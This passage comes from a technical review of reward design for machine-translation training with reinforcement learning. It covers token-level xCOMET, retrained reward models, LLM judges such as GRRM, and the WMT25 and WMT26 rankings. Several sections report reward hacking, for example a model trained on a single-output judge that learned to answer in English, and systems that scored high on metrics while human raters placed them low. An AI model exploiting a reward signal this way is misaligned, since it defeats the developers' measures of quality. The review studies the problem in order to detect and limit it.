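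With their preferred numbers, a correct token gets 8, a minor error 4, a major error 2 and a critical error 1. In the train example, with one token per word, "The train is not running today" scores 6 × 8 = 48. If xCOMET marks "drive" as a minor error, "The train does not drive today" scores 44. "The train is running today" could score 40 with no error marked, because the missing "not" has no token to penalise. xCOMET may mark a neighbouring word instead, but this kind of reward is not well suited to omissions.

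The example also shows a possible incentive to write longer translations, because every token adds to the total reward and even a critical error adds 1. Ramos and colleagues say PPO's cap on each update helps limit this bias towards length.

The experiment compared five ways of turning error severity into a reward, using the NLLB model for English-to-French translation. The first row shows the model after ordinary fine-tuning, before any training with a reward.

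| Rewards | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | BLEU | COMET-22 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 45.63 | 86.01 | 74.41 |
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 45.44 | 85.87 | 74.23 |
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 45.68 | 85.97 | 74.33 |
| MQM reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 41.47 | 82.20 | 70.45 |
| Custom | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 46.58 | 87.17 | 75.58 |
| Custom reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 45.89 | 85.90 | 74.39 |

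Only the custom numbers clearly helped. MQM-style penalties made almost no difference, even though they were the obvious choice for a metric trained on MQM. Ramos and colleagues credit the custom version's gradual steps, but the reversed custom version has steps of the same sizes and hardly improved on fine-tuning. They also made this comparison on the test set used for their main English-to-French results, so part of the custom version's lead may come from picking the best of five.

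The chrF score fell from 67.6 to 60.1 with the custom rewards, while BLEU rose. Ramos and colleagues suggest that training favoured token-level features over character-level accuracy. However, chrF stayed between 59.7 and 60.7 with all five sets of rewards, even though BLEU ranged from 41.5 to 46.6. Such a constant drop looks more like a difference in how they calculated chrF than a change in the translations. The drop didn't occur in English to German.

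For English to German, two professional translators rated 200 sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. CPO in the table is a method related to DPO, and here it uses xCOMET scores to select the preferred outputs.

| Training | BLEU | COMET-22 | CometKiwi | BLEURT | Translator 1 | Translator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 43.07 | 87.18 | 72.57 | 76.35 | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| CPO | 42.30 | 87.02 | 73.08 | 76.70 | 59.5 | 53.2 |
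| xCOMET, whole sentence | 43.09 | 87.18 | 72.84 | 76.72 | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| xCOMET, token by token | 42.63 | 88.27 | 75.16 | 77.60 | 66.9 | 56.1 |

Token-level rewards gave the best scores on all three learned metrics: COMET-22, CometKiwi and BLEURT. BLEURT is the more useful check here because the other two belong to the same family as xCOMET. But the translators' average ratings were practically tied, at 61.5 for token-level rewards and 62.2 for sentence-level ones. They rated both above fine-tuning alone.

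CPO raised CometKiwi and BLEURT scores above those of the fine-tuned model, yet both translators gave its translations the lowest ratings, one of them by 5 points. BLEU fell slightly, but a developer might have attributed that to paraphrasing.

In a second human comparison, token-level rewards did better than sentence-level ones. Ramos and colleagues trained Tower, a language model specialised in translation, and sampled WMT 2024 texts evenly across four length ranges. The token-level version averaged 82.6 and the sentence-level version 80.3. The advantage was larger on longer texts, as one would expect, since a single score gives less information about each word of a long text. This comparison is the most direct human evidence in this section that changing a reward's form can improve translations.

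The method takes little more computation than an ordinary xCOMET reward, but much more than BLEU. In the experiments, the xCOMET model processed 764 tokens a second, compared with 224,000 for BLEU.

### Retraining the reward model

In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the video platform Bilibili wanted to translate colloquial Chinese subtitles into English. They had no human translations, so they used GPT-4o's as targets. In their first attempt, which failed, they trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model to score GPT-4o's translation above that of Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve.

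The reward model picked GPT-4o's translation 99.5% of the time, but it could have done so by recognising each model's style, because all the good examples came from one model and all the bad ones from another. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen on this reward with GRPO, the reward kept rising. GPT-4o at first rated Qwen's output closer to its own translations, but the gap then widened, and Qwen began to add content that was not in the source. This is the same pattern as in Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiments, with GPT-4o here serving as the gold scorer.

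Li and colleagues blame the fixed reward model, which had only learned to judge Qwen's original output. Their solution alternates between two steps:

1. Generate new translations with the current translator, and train the reward model to score GPT-4o's (or the human reference) above them. Mix in some of the translator's older output, and leave out pairs that are nearly identical.
2. Freeze the reward model and train the translator on it by GRPO.

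Between rounds, the reward model is retrained with exploits from the previous round as bad examples. On the subtitles, retraining helped at first. The accuracy rating given by GPT-4o rose from 2.52 before training to 2.69 after the first round and 3.28 after the second, compared with 2.97 for ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4o's translations. In the third round the rating fell to 3.06 while CometKiwi continued to rise slightly, from 66.27 to 66.49, so retraining had delayed the divergence between the two scores but not ended it.

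For WMT news translation, Li and colleagues added BLEU to the reward by giving the reward model a second output that predicts a translation's BLEU score, so the reward needs no reference while the translation model trains. The table shows English-to-Chinese results with and without this addition.

| Stage | BLEU, ranking only | CometKiwi, ranking only | BLEU, with BLEU prediction | CometKiwi, with BLEU prediction |
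|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.50 | 65.41 | 31.50 | 65.41 |
| Round 1 | 33.34 | 69.64 | 34.76 | 69.12 |
| Round 2 | 31.74 | 70.83 | 38.62 | 69.72 |
| Round 3 | 30.14 | 71.91 | 39.39 | 72.60 |

When the reward left out BLEU, BLEU scores fell after the first round while CometKiwi scores rose, much as Ye and colleagues had found. Both scores kept rising when the reward included BLEU. This is stronger evidence for using BLEU as a lexical anchor than Ye and colleagues' results, because CometKiwi was not part of the reward and still ended higher with the anchor than without it.

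The gains over simpler training are modest, however. Three rounds of reinforcement learning scored 0.6 BLEU points and 1.2 CometKiwi points higher than fine-tuning on the reference translations, which reached 38.77 and 71.39. According to the WMT25 estimates, raters are likely to notice a difference in quality only when CometKiwi scores are at least about 4.8 points apart. Reinforcement learning also lowered both scores in every round for English to German, which was not in the training data. BLEU fell from 27.23 to 25.25 overall and CometKiwi from 71.53 to 68.74, though fine-tuning lowered them even more.

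GPT-4o's scores are weak evidence of subtitle quality because they measured how close the model had come to GPT-4o's own translations. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scoring with human evaluation, but their main results contain no human ratings. The method is also limited because it always trains the reward model to prefer the target to the translator's version, even once the translator's version is sometimes better.

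### Learning from pairs

A reward model can also learn from human ratings in the form of comparisons. COMET learns to reproduce a rating, including whatever noise it contains. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, instead took pairs of rated translations of the same source and minimised

−log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) − m )

where r is the metric's score, y⁺ is the translation with the higher human rating and m is the difference between the two ratings. The metric has to put the better translation ahead by a margin that reflects how much better it is. After training, it scores translations one at a time, like COMET.

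This loss depends only on differences between scores, so nothing stops all the scores from growing. In an early version, they averaged 17. Tan and Monz added a penalty for scores outside the range from −3 to 3. The penalty also raised average agreement with human raters from 65.9% to 72.9%.

They then tested ReMedy in training. Using CPO, they tuned the translation model ALMA-13B on a fixed set of reference translations and outputs from GPT-4 and ALMA, ranked by either xCOMET or ReMedy. On the WMT 2022 test set, the model trained with ReMedy scored 29.8 BLEU and 85.9 COMET-22, against 28.6 and 85.6 for the one trained with xCOMET. xCOMET itself also scored the ReMedy-trained model slightly higher (90.3 against 90.2). But the COMET-22 gain is below the 0.41 points at which a difference is likely to be statistically significant, and there were no human ratings.

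The experiment with ReMedy was very unlikely to produce reward hacking. ReMedy only ranked existing translations, so the model could not generate new outputs and learn which ones ReMedy scored too highly.

ReMedy might well give high scores to output in the wrong language. Learning from pairs reduces this weakness but doesn't remove it. On the ACES tests, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, ReMedy's largest version scored 0.31 on wrong-language errors with a reference and 0.04 without one. COMET-22 scored −0.32, so it usually rated the wrong-language output higher, while chrF scored 0.69.

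### Language models as judges

Some developers now prompt a language model to grade each translation and use the grade as the reward. In *Translate-R1* (2026), a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters grades each translation's accuracy and completeness against a reference. The reward is the sum of the two grades divided by 4. If each grade is a whole number from 0 to 2, as the formula suggests, only five rewards are possible, and many candidate translations will tie.

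Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro graded translations one at a time, it gave between 28% and 64% of them the highest possible score, depending on the test set. If all the candidates in a GRPO group get that score, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that source sentence.

A judge that scores one translation at a time can also miss serious errors. In one example, a Chinese notice offers all meals at a "seven-five discount", which means customers pay 75% of the price. DeepSeek-R1 gave 10 out of 10 to both the correct translation, "25% off", and the incorrect one, "75% off", when it scored them separately. When it scored them together, it gave the correct translation 10 and the incorrect one 1.

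Yang and colleagues therefore built GRRM, a reward model that reads the whole group together. It is a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Given the source and up to four candidates, it writes a comparison, ranks the candidates and scores each one. They trained it first on Gemini 2.5 Pro's rankings of about 18,800 groups of Chinese–English translations, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for ordering pairs correctly.

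On the five test sets with human ratings, GRRM and CometKiwi-XXL ranked translations about equally accurately, averaging 62.5% and 62.8%. On a special set of idioms, slang and technical terms, GRRM scored 73.9% and CometKiwi 46.7%. With that set included, GRRM had the highest average of the trained reward models (64.4%, against 60.2% for CometKiwi). Its lead over CometKiwi therefore comes from difficult language, and the special set was scored on the assumption that an expert's translation is always better than a weak model's.

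### Five rewards for one translator

Yang and colleagues compared rewards by using them to train a Qwen2.5-7B model that reasons before translating, using GRPO with groups of four. The pairwise reward model in the table learned from comparisons, like ReMedy, and the single-output judge is a Qwen model trained to grade each translation alone. The scores, out of 100, come from another language model, gpt-oss-120b, which also received the reference.

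| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.50 | 76.80 | 65.71 |
| BLEURT | 88.21 | 85.52 | 82.00 |
| CometKiwi | 88.78 | 84.50 | 75.40 |
| Pairwise reward model | 88.86 | 76.99 | 64.93 |
| Single-output judge | 89.01 | 45.54 | 8.15 |
| GRRM | 89.85 | 87.91 | 83.86 |

The model trained with the single-output judge learned to answer in English when the user had asked for another language, and the judge's scores rose almost to their maximum early in training. For Chinese to English, where English is correct, the same model scored higher than those trained on BLEURT and CometKiwi, so a developer who tested only that direction would have missed the problem.

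BLEURT did surprisingly well as a reward. The model trained on it scored 82, less than 2 points behind GRRM on the seven languages, and was ahead on BLEURT itself, as expected. It evidently didn't find anything like the hotel review, which could not have scored that high.

Yang and colleagues report severe reward hacking with the pairwise reward model as well, but the hacking depended on the setup. In a second experiment, with a model that translates without reasoning, the pairwise reward did almost as well as GRRM, scoring 85.44 against 85.19 for English to Chinese and 78.21 against 78.88 for the seven languages. With the single-output judge, the score collapsed again, to 7.13.

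Two differences between the experiments may explain this. The reasoning model had been fine-tuned only on Chinese and English, while the other had been trained on all the languages, so the reasoning model was probably more likely to answer in English to begin with. Yang and colleagues also found ordinary GRPO unstable and added a term that keeps raising the probability of above-average outputs, which they weighted ten times more heavily for the model without reasoning.

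GRRM's resistance to wrong-language output makes sense, because an English answer stands out beside three Chinese ones. This protection disappears if all four answers are in English, because GRRM would still rank them and the best would get a positive advantage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a ranking can't penalize a whole group and suggest adding an absolute measure of quality.

The evaluation is only partly independent of the reward. GRRM learned from Gemini, and the judges came from other developers, but Gehrmann's comparison of Gemini and GPT-5 suggests that language models share many preferences. MetricX-24 provides better evidence because it was not part of the reward. Its average error score for the seven languages fell from 6.02 to 3.41. On the difficult idioms and slang, BLEURT and the judges disagreed, and no human raters checked which was right. BLEURT scored SeedX-PPO,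 another translation model of the same size, above the GRRM-trained model, while GPT-5.6-Luna preferred the GRRM-trained model in 56% of direct comparisons and SeedX-PPO in 40%.

A reference doesn't necessarily protect a language-model judge either. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run outside translation in which the judge could compare each answer with the correct solution. The run collapsed because the judge still accepted single symbols and empty phrases that introduce an answer. Judges that explain their scores are easier to inspect. *Remedy-R* (2025) trains one on 60,000 pairs of translations and uses its explanations to revise translations. The judge has not yet been tested as a training reward, which would be a harder test.

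### How long the rewards held up

A reward that gives good results after a short run may still fail in a longer one, as happened with Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' Tibetan model. Training steps aren't directly comparable between studies, but the table gives a rough idea of how thoroughly each design has been tested.

| Design | Extent of training | Quality measure followed during training |
|---|---|---|
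| BLEU + COMET | one pass over 20,000 pairs, about 1,250 steps | BLEU, COMET, CometKiwi |
| Token-level xCOMET | until the reward levelled off | the reward |
| RIVAL | three rounds | GPT-4o |
| ReMedy with CPO | fixed set of translations | none |
| GRRM | two passes over about 150,000 examples | the reward |

None of these runs shows that a design resists long optimisation. Ramos and colleagues give a steadily rising reward as their evidence that token-level xCOMET is stable, but the reward also rose steadily in the runs that collapsed. GRRM's reward rose more slowly than the single-output judge's and stayed below its maximum, so it could still give candidates different scores at the end of training. This is a reason to expect GRRM to keep working for longer, but it does not measure translation quality.

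The sum of BLEU and COMET has a somewhat better record, because both scores rose throughout the run, and so did CometKiwi, which was not part of the reward. But CometKiwi is so similar to COMET that both can miss the same error, such as a wrong year, and BLEU drops only slightly for one wrong number in a long sentence.

RIVAL is the only design that updates the reward model as the translator changes. On news, the version with BLEU was still improving on both metrics when training stopped after the third round. On subtitles, GPT-4o's ratings of the version without BLEU had already begun to fall.

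## How human judges rate systems trained on metrics

Most of the training experiments so far used one metric to check another. WMT's human ratings of finished systems are a stronger check. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT (Shy for short), a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in WMT's automatic ranking in all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues report that human judges rated it considerably below the best systems. The judges rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro above the other machine systems in 14 of the 16 pairs they evaluated.

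Tencent trained Shy with GRPO, using a reward that combined xCOMET-XXL and a judge built on the language model DeepSeek-V3. The result therefore looks like overoptimisation in a finished system, though other explanations account for parts of it.

### How WMT built its automatic ranking

WMT received entries from 36 teams and could not afford human ratings for all of them. The organisers picked about 18 systems per language pair with the help of a combined score, AutoRank. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* lists five components of this score for most pairs. Two were ESA-style scores from the language models GPT-4.1 and Command A, which were given GEMBA-ESA prompts and no reference translation. The other three were learned metrics: MetricX-24-XL and xCOMET-XL with references, and CometKiwi-XL without.

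For each component, AutoRank converts a system's average score x into

z = (x − median) / (best − 25th percentile)

where the median, the best score and the 25th percentile come from all systems in that language pair. Using the 25th percentile instead of the lowest score stops a few terrible systems from squeezing the differences among the good ones. AutoRank then averages the five z values with equal weights and stretches the result so that the best of N systems gets 1 and the worst gets N.

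One component, xCOMET-XL, is a smaller version of the metric in Shy's reward, and CometKiwi-XL belongs to the same family. MetricX comes from a different developer but was also trained largely on WMT ratings. The two judges use a method similar to the DeepSeek-V3 judge's but are different models. The published scores for English to Egyptian Arabic show how much each component contributed to Shy's lead over Gemini.

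| Component | Shy | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy's lead in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.552 | +0.80 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.267 | +0.72 |
| MetricX-24-XL (sign flipped) | −5.7 | −7.6 | +0.45 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 | −0.33 |
| Average | | | +0.30 |

Shy's lead came entirely from the learned metrics, and most of it from the two closest to its reward. With the judges alone, Shy would have come eighth of 37 systems. The two judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, also competed and would both have finished ahead of Shy, so they may have favoured their own output. The organisers had hoped that combining different kinds of metric would limit the advantage of systems tuned to one of them, but they acknowledged that learned metrics tend to agree, and in AutoRank the three learned metrics outweighed the two judges.

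### Shy's human ranks

Shy's human rank varied greatly by language. A range such as 8–12 covers the places that the ratings could not separate.

| Target language | Automatic rank | Human rank |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1 | 1–3 |
| Chinese | 1 | 2–4 |
| Estonian | 1 | 5–6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 |

The two rankings nearly agree in Korean and Chinese. In Egyptian Arabic, the annotators gave Shy an average score of 3.2 out of 100 and the human translation 78.5.

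Other systems moved in the opposite direction. The next table shows the automatic scores for Egyptian Arabic alongside the human ranks from Kocmi and colleagues.

| System | Automatic rank (of 37) | CometKiwi-XL | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy | 1 | 0.658 | 11–16 |
| Command A | 15 | 0.533 | 3 |
| IRB-MT | 22 | 0.532 | 7 |
| Command R7B | 25 | 0.588 | 11–14 |

IRB-MT is an ordinary Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, used with a set of prompts and without further training. The annotators still placed it clearly above Shy. It got a human rating only because the organisers reserved places for the eight best constrained systems, meaning those with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters. Qwen3-235B was three places higher in the automatic ranking but got no human rating.

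### Did the reward cause the gap?

Shy's size partly explains how human judges rated it. A model with 7 billion parameters would normally translate less well than the best commercial systems, whatever reward it was trained on. Among constrained systems, Shy was in the winning group in 10 language pairs, and the organisers of WMT26 (2026) recommended it in their call for entries as a starting point for new participants. But its size can't explain why it scored higher than Gemini on the metrics.

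The results for Bhojpuri and Maasai, the two languages with the least data, are harder to interpret. The organisers considered learned metrics unreliable for both and ranked systems by chrF++ alone. Shy came 21st of 35 in Bhojpuri, with 28.8 points to Gemini's 40.6, as one would expect if its first places in other languages depended on overoptimising learned metrics. But Shy also came first in Maasai, which counts against that explanation because learned metrics could not have raised its rank there. The difference may simply be due to Shy's training data covering the two languages unequally.

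In Egyptian Arabic, the most likely failure is output in Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, which probably made CometKiwi scores misleading across the whole WMT25 field. The public translation service that WMT calls ONLINE-B scored 0.627 on CometKiwi, far above Gemini's 0.552, and nothing suggests that its developers tuned it to WMT's metrics. CometKiwi's scores for Shy's Arabic would therefore probably have been misleading even without reward training.

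This doesn't rule out the reward as a cause. If a metric scores Standard Arabic above Egyptian, GRPO will reinforce Standard Arabic whenever the model produces both. The metric's blind spot and the training could both have contributed, and the final ratings can't show how much each did.

Japanese is a better test, because dialect is unlikely to explain the fall from 1st to 8th–12th, which is still large. Human ratings are noisy, however, and the annotators at WMT25 often disagreed. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators each rated 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Noise like this can shift a system by a few places, but it is unlikely to explain the Japanese result and can't explain a score of 3.2.

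Shy's ranking is good evidence that the metrics overrated it, but much weaker evidence that the reward made its translations worse. Settling that second question would require human ratings of Shy from before and after GRPO, and WMT rated only the finished system. It isn't even clear how much GRPO contributed to that system. In their summary of the entries, Kocmi and colleagues describe Shy's training as fine-tuning and preference tuning, and don't mention reinforcement learning.

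### Metric-based systems that people liked

Alibaba's developers built Algharb using preference tuning, MBR decoding and quality estimation, and annotators ranked it first for English to Chinese. It is the best counterexample to a general claim that people dislike systems built with metrics. The table compares it with other entries. The last column gives each system's best result in any language pair, which favours teams that entered many pairs.

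| System | Base model (parameters) | Methods listed besides fine-tuning | Best human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algharb | Qwen 3 (14 billion) | preference tuning, MBR, QE | 1 (Chinese) |
| Wenyiil | Qwen 3 (14 billion) | preference tuning, MBR, QE, ensemble, post-editing | 1–3 (Ukrainian) |
| Shy | Hunyuan (7 billion) | preference tuning, prompting | 1–3 (Korean) |
| GemTrans | Gemma 3 (27 billion) | reinforcement learning, post-editing | 1–4 (Italian) |
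| Laniqo | EuroLLM (9 billion) | preference tuning, MBR, QE, rules | 12–17 (Estonian) |

Algharb and Laniqo list almost the same methods but got very different results. For English to Czech, Laniqo had the second-highest xCOMET score (0.608, behind Shy's 0.639), but its score from GPT-4.1 was 69.9, compared with 91.5 for Gemini. Algharb had a lower xCOMET score, 0.552, but a GPT-4.1 score of 85.0. Human ratings would be better evidence than GPT-4.1's, but the pattern resembles the metric interference that Pombal and colleagues found in MBR decoding. Algharb's stronger base model may have mattered more than any difference in how the teams used metrics, because choosing the wrong candidate does less harm when all the candidates are good.

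Direct Quality Optimization, presented at the same conference, is a variant of DPO that uses a QE model as a proxy for human preferences. Its developers confirmed the improvement with human evaluation as well as metrics. They also found that quality rose in languages left out of the preference training. A model that had only learned to exploit the metric's quirks in one language would be less likely to improve in others.

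### TranslateGemma and a test of MetricX

Google's TranslateGemma, from January 2026, is a family of open translation models built on Gemma 3. Google trained the models by reinforcement learning with rewards that include MetricX in its QE mode and AutoMQM, a model that marks errors in the style of MQM. In Google's human evaluation of ten WMT25 language pairs, TranslateGemma mostly did better than Gemma 3. This supports the training recipe as a whole, but it doesn't show whether MetricX still scores TranslateGemma's translations accurately.

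In an experiment at WMT26, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026, *In the Blind*) created substitutes for human references in language pairs that had none. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents, some with several prompts, producing up to 26 candidates per document. They then kept the candidate that MetricX-24 scored best, after penalizing output in the wrong language and applying rules to break near-ties.

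The penalty was necessary. An earlier version that ranked candidates by MetricX and CometKiwi had picked 154 documents that a language identifier flagged as being in the wrong language. Of the 198 documents for Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. (Nine of the 154 were false alarms, in which the identifier took Indonesian for Malay.)

Selection by MetricX favoured the specialised translation models. TranslateGemma supplied 809 of the selected documents and Tencent's HY-MT1.5 another 559, although each had produced only one candidate per document. GPT-5.5 supplied 764 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 673, with up to five candidates each. The two specialised models thus accounted for 2 of the 26 candidate sets but 42% of the selections.

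Kanojia and colleagues entered their selection in the WMT competition as PseudoRef, and WMT's annotators rated it the same way as the other systems. The table splits the results by where the chosen translation came from. "Open models" covers TranslateGemma, HY-MT1.5 and three others. The last three columns show PseudoRef's lead or deficit on the same segments, in ESA points.

| Chosen translation | Segments | PseudoRef's ESA score | Against Gemini 3.1 Pro | Against Lumen | Against GPT-5.5 |
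|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-5.5 or Gemini | 4,912 | 81.4 | −1.4 | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| From open models | 2,541 | 65.2 | −17.3 | −15.2 | −14.4 |
| Spoken texts, from GPT-5.5 or Gemini | 584 | 80.1 | +0.4 | +3.5 | +1.7 |
| Spoken texts, from open models | 931 | 52.5 | −25.5 | −23.7 | −23.7 |

Whenever MetricX selected an open model's translation, it ranked that translation above candidates from GPT-5.5 and Gemini for the same document. Human judges rated these selections 14 to 17 points below the translations by those two systems and other strong entrants. The texts were no harder, since Gemini's own entry scored 82.5 on these segments and 82.8 on the others. Kanojia and colleagues estimate that always selecting a GPT-5.5 or Gemini candidate would have raised PseudoRef's score from 75.9 to about 81.

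Some of the data are consistent with TranslateGemma having learned to exploit MetricX, but HY-MT1.5 scored nearly as well on MetricX even though Tencent had by then moved to a different kind of reward. MetricX may give higher scores to translations in the style of specialised models. The published ratings also combine all five open models, so they don't show how TranslateGemma's translations scored alone.

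Speech recognition errors in the spoken texts may be another cause. The models and MetricX worked from automatic transcripts, while the annotators watched the original video. A translation that corrects a recognition error departs from the transcript, so MetricX may penalise it even though it is right. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the deficit against Gemini on segments from open models is still about 12 or 13 points without the spoken texts.

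The deficit shows that MetricX failed to detect a difference in quality that was obvious to people. A developer who used MetricX to compare TranslateGemma with Gemini would probably miss it too. The deficit doesn't measure damage done by reward training, because TranslateGemma could be a weaker translator than Gemini for many other reasons.

### From metrics to rubrics and judges

Within months of WMT25, Tencent changed its approach for HY-MT1.5, released in December 2025, using rewards based on a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model applies to each translation. Unlike a single xCOMET score, a rubric can include explicit requirements, such as the correct dialect or complete content. The language model still has to recognise violations, and the translation system can exploit it like any other learned reward.

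*Hy-MT3*, which describes the third generation of these models, says the evaluation methods changed because neural metrics are poor at telling strong systems apart and explaining where they fail. Its main measure is a rubric called TransRubric, in which a language model lists each error with its type and severity and then gives a score from 0 to 100. When the same model judges scored a translation ten times, the standard deviation was 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 among the ten human annotators. The paper concludes that TransRubric is far more consistent than people.

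That comparison is misleading because it sets repeated scores from the same judges against single scores from ten different people, and a judge can repeat the same mistake. The accuracy results are more informative. TransRubric agreed with the experts on 59.9% of translation pairs, while the annotators averaged 54.7%. It beat seven of the ten annotators, even though the experts produced their scores by revising the annotators' own. But a reward that is right on 60% of pairs still produces many wrong updates.

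The choice of judge also affects the ranking. TransRubric averages scores from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. In the general translation tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in its reasoning mode came first on TransRubric with 94.1, compared with 91.8 for Claude Opus 5.5. When a model from OpenAI judged the same translations, Claude came first with 83.3 and DeepSeek came fourth with 82.7. DeepSeek may have favoured its own style. A developer who uses one of these judges both to train a system and to report its results repeats the problem that AutoRank had with Shy.

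### Lumen, a system trained on a judge

Lumen, Alibaba's entry at WMT26, allows a better test of rewards from a language-model judge because both its developers and WMT evaluated it. In *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used xCOMET-XXL only to filter the training data. The reward came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which they prompted to grade accuracy and grammar from 0 to 100, with a reference translation where one was available.

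In each training step, Lumen generated eight translations of a source text and the judge ranked them. The method, an online version of M²PO, paired the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. For each of the four pairs it minimised

−w log σ(βδ − m)

Here δ measures how far the model has shifted probability from the worse translation to the better one since this stage began, as in DPO, and w is the pair's weight. The margin m grows with the difference between the two scores, so a pair graded 95 and 40 requires a larger shift than one graded 82 and 80, whereas basic DPO treats them alike.

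The reward graded only translation quality, so Lumen remained weaker at following instructions about style, terminology and format, and the team used a larger Qwen model to teach it to follow them. Before submission, rules flagged outputs with an abnormal length, repeated passages, too little text in the right script, or source text copied without translation. Penalties had to catch much the same failures in the QE training runs.

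Wang and colleagues evaluated Lumen with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that had supplied its training reward. On a scale from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave Lumen 4.60, GPT-5.5 4.63 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.59. These scores alone would be poor evidence, for the same reason as Shy's xCOMET score.

The human ratings mostly confirm this. In the PseudoRef comparison, Lumen and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each rated against the same set of translations, and their leads were similar. Where those translations came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, Lumen led by 2.1 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.4. Where they came from open models, the leads were 15.2 and 17.3 points. Human raters therefore put Lumen close to Gemini and somewhat ahead of GPT-5.5, a strong result for a 14-billion-parameter model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge, since the training had several other stages, but there is no sign of a collapse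 like Shy's in Arabic.

### Did the gap recur at WMT26?

This question can't be answered directly from the WMT26 results. The organisers decided beforehand not to release a preliminary automatic ranking and to have people judge almost every system, so there is no exact counterpart to Shy's two sets of ranks. They also switched from ordinary to contrastive ESA.

The metrics' agreement with human ratings is indirect evidence of how judges rate systems trained on those metrics. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results from the WMT26 evaluation task for eight translation directions. The segment-level figure is the correlation, across pairs of translations, between the difference in the metric's scores and the difference in the annotators' scores.

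| Evaluator | System level (SPA) | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| TransRubric with Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.920 | 0.744 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| GEMBA with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.724 | 0.426 |

xCOMET and CometKiwi again ranked systems worse than chrF did, so a ranking built on them would probably have misplaced some entrants again. The figures also correct the claim in *Hy-MT3* that every evaluator based on a language model clearly beats the conventional metrics. The Llama judge was behind chrF at both levels. At the segment level, it was also behind COMET-22 and xCOMET.

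Strong automatic evaluators can still misjudge particular kinds of text. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an evaluator that ranked translations written by humans from scratch 13th on average and post-edited machine translations close to first. Its developers could not tell whether this reflected a real difference in quality. The human ratings suggest that it mostly did not. Human raters scored translations from scratch 5.7 points higher than PseudoRef on the same segments, and post-edited ones 5.8 points higher. A system trained on such an evaluator might learn to imitate post-edited machine translation instead of good human translation.

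The AI company Cohere says in *North Small Translate* (2026) that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation. It used GPT-5.6 to judge translations of the WMT26 texts, but still reported xCOMET scores on an older test set.

In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) compared QE metrics with language models that judged two translations at a time and voted for a winner. They tested both on WMT25's human ratings before choosing a method for their own entry. For each source text, they drew eight translations from the competing systems. The table shows each method's correlation with the human ranking (Kendall's τ) and how often it found the best of the eight. A random choice would find it 12.5% of the time.

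| Method | Chinese: τ | Chinese: best found | Russian: τ | Russian: best found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, pairwise | 0.22 | 20.2% | 0.31 | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, pairwise | 0.17 | 21.7% | 0.22 | 29.5% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 0.02 | 18.2% | 0.06 | 17.5% |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.02 | 15.2% | 0.02 | 11.0% |

Wu and colleagues say that the traditional metrics completely fail. That is nearly true for ranking all eight translations, but MetricX did better than chance at finding the best one in Chinese and was only slightly behind the much more expensive judges. Some of the eight translations came from systems that developers had tuned to metrics, which would make the metrics look worse than they do on ordinary output.

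In their WMT26 entry, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash choose among translations that it and GPT-5.4 had written. Human judges ranked the entry among the strongest systems, about level with GPT-5.5. The strength of the candidate translations contributed to this result, as it had to the results of Algharb's metrics the year before.

Human rankings also depend on how they are calculated. PseudoRef came 13th of 44 systems when Kanojia and colleagues averaged over segments and 20th when they averaged over documents, while post-edited human translation rose from 8th to 2nd. The rankings differ because each spoken document counts as a single segment, while a software document can have up to 37. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also found that ESA and MQM ranked the same systems inconsistently. A difference of a few places between an automatic and a human ranking is therefore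 weak evidence of reward hacking. PseudoRef's gap of 14 to 17 points behind the open models' translations is much harder to attribute to the ranking method, because the systems were compared on identical segments.
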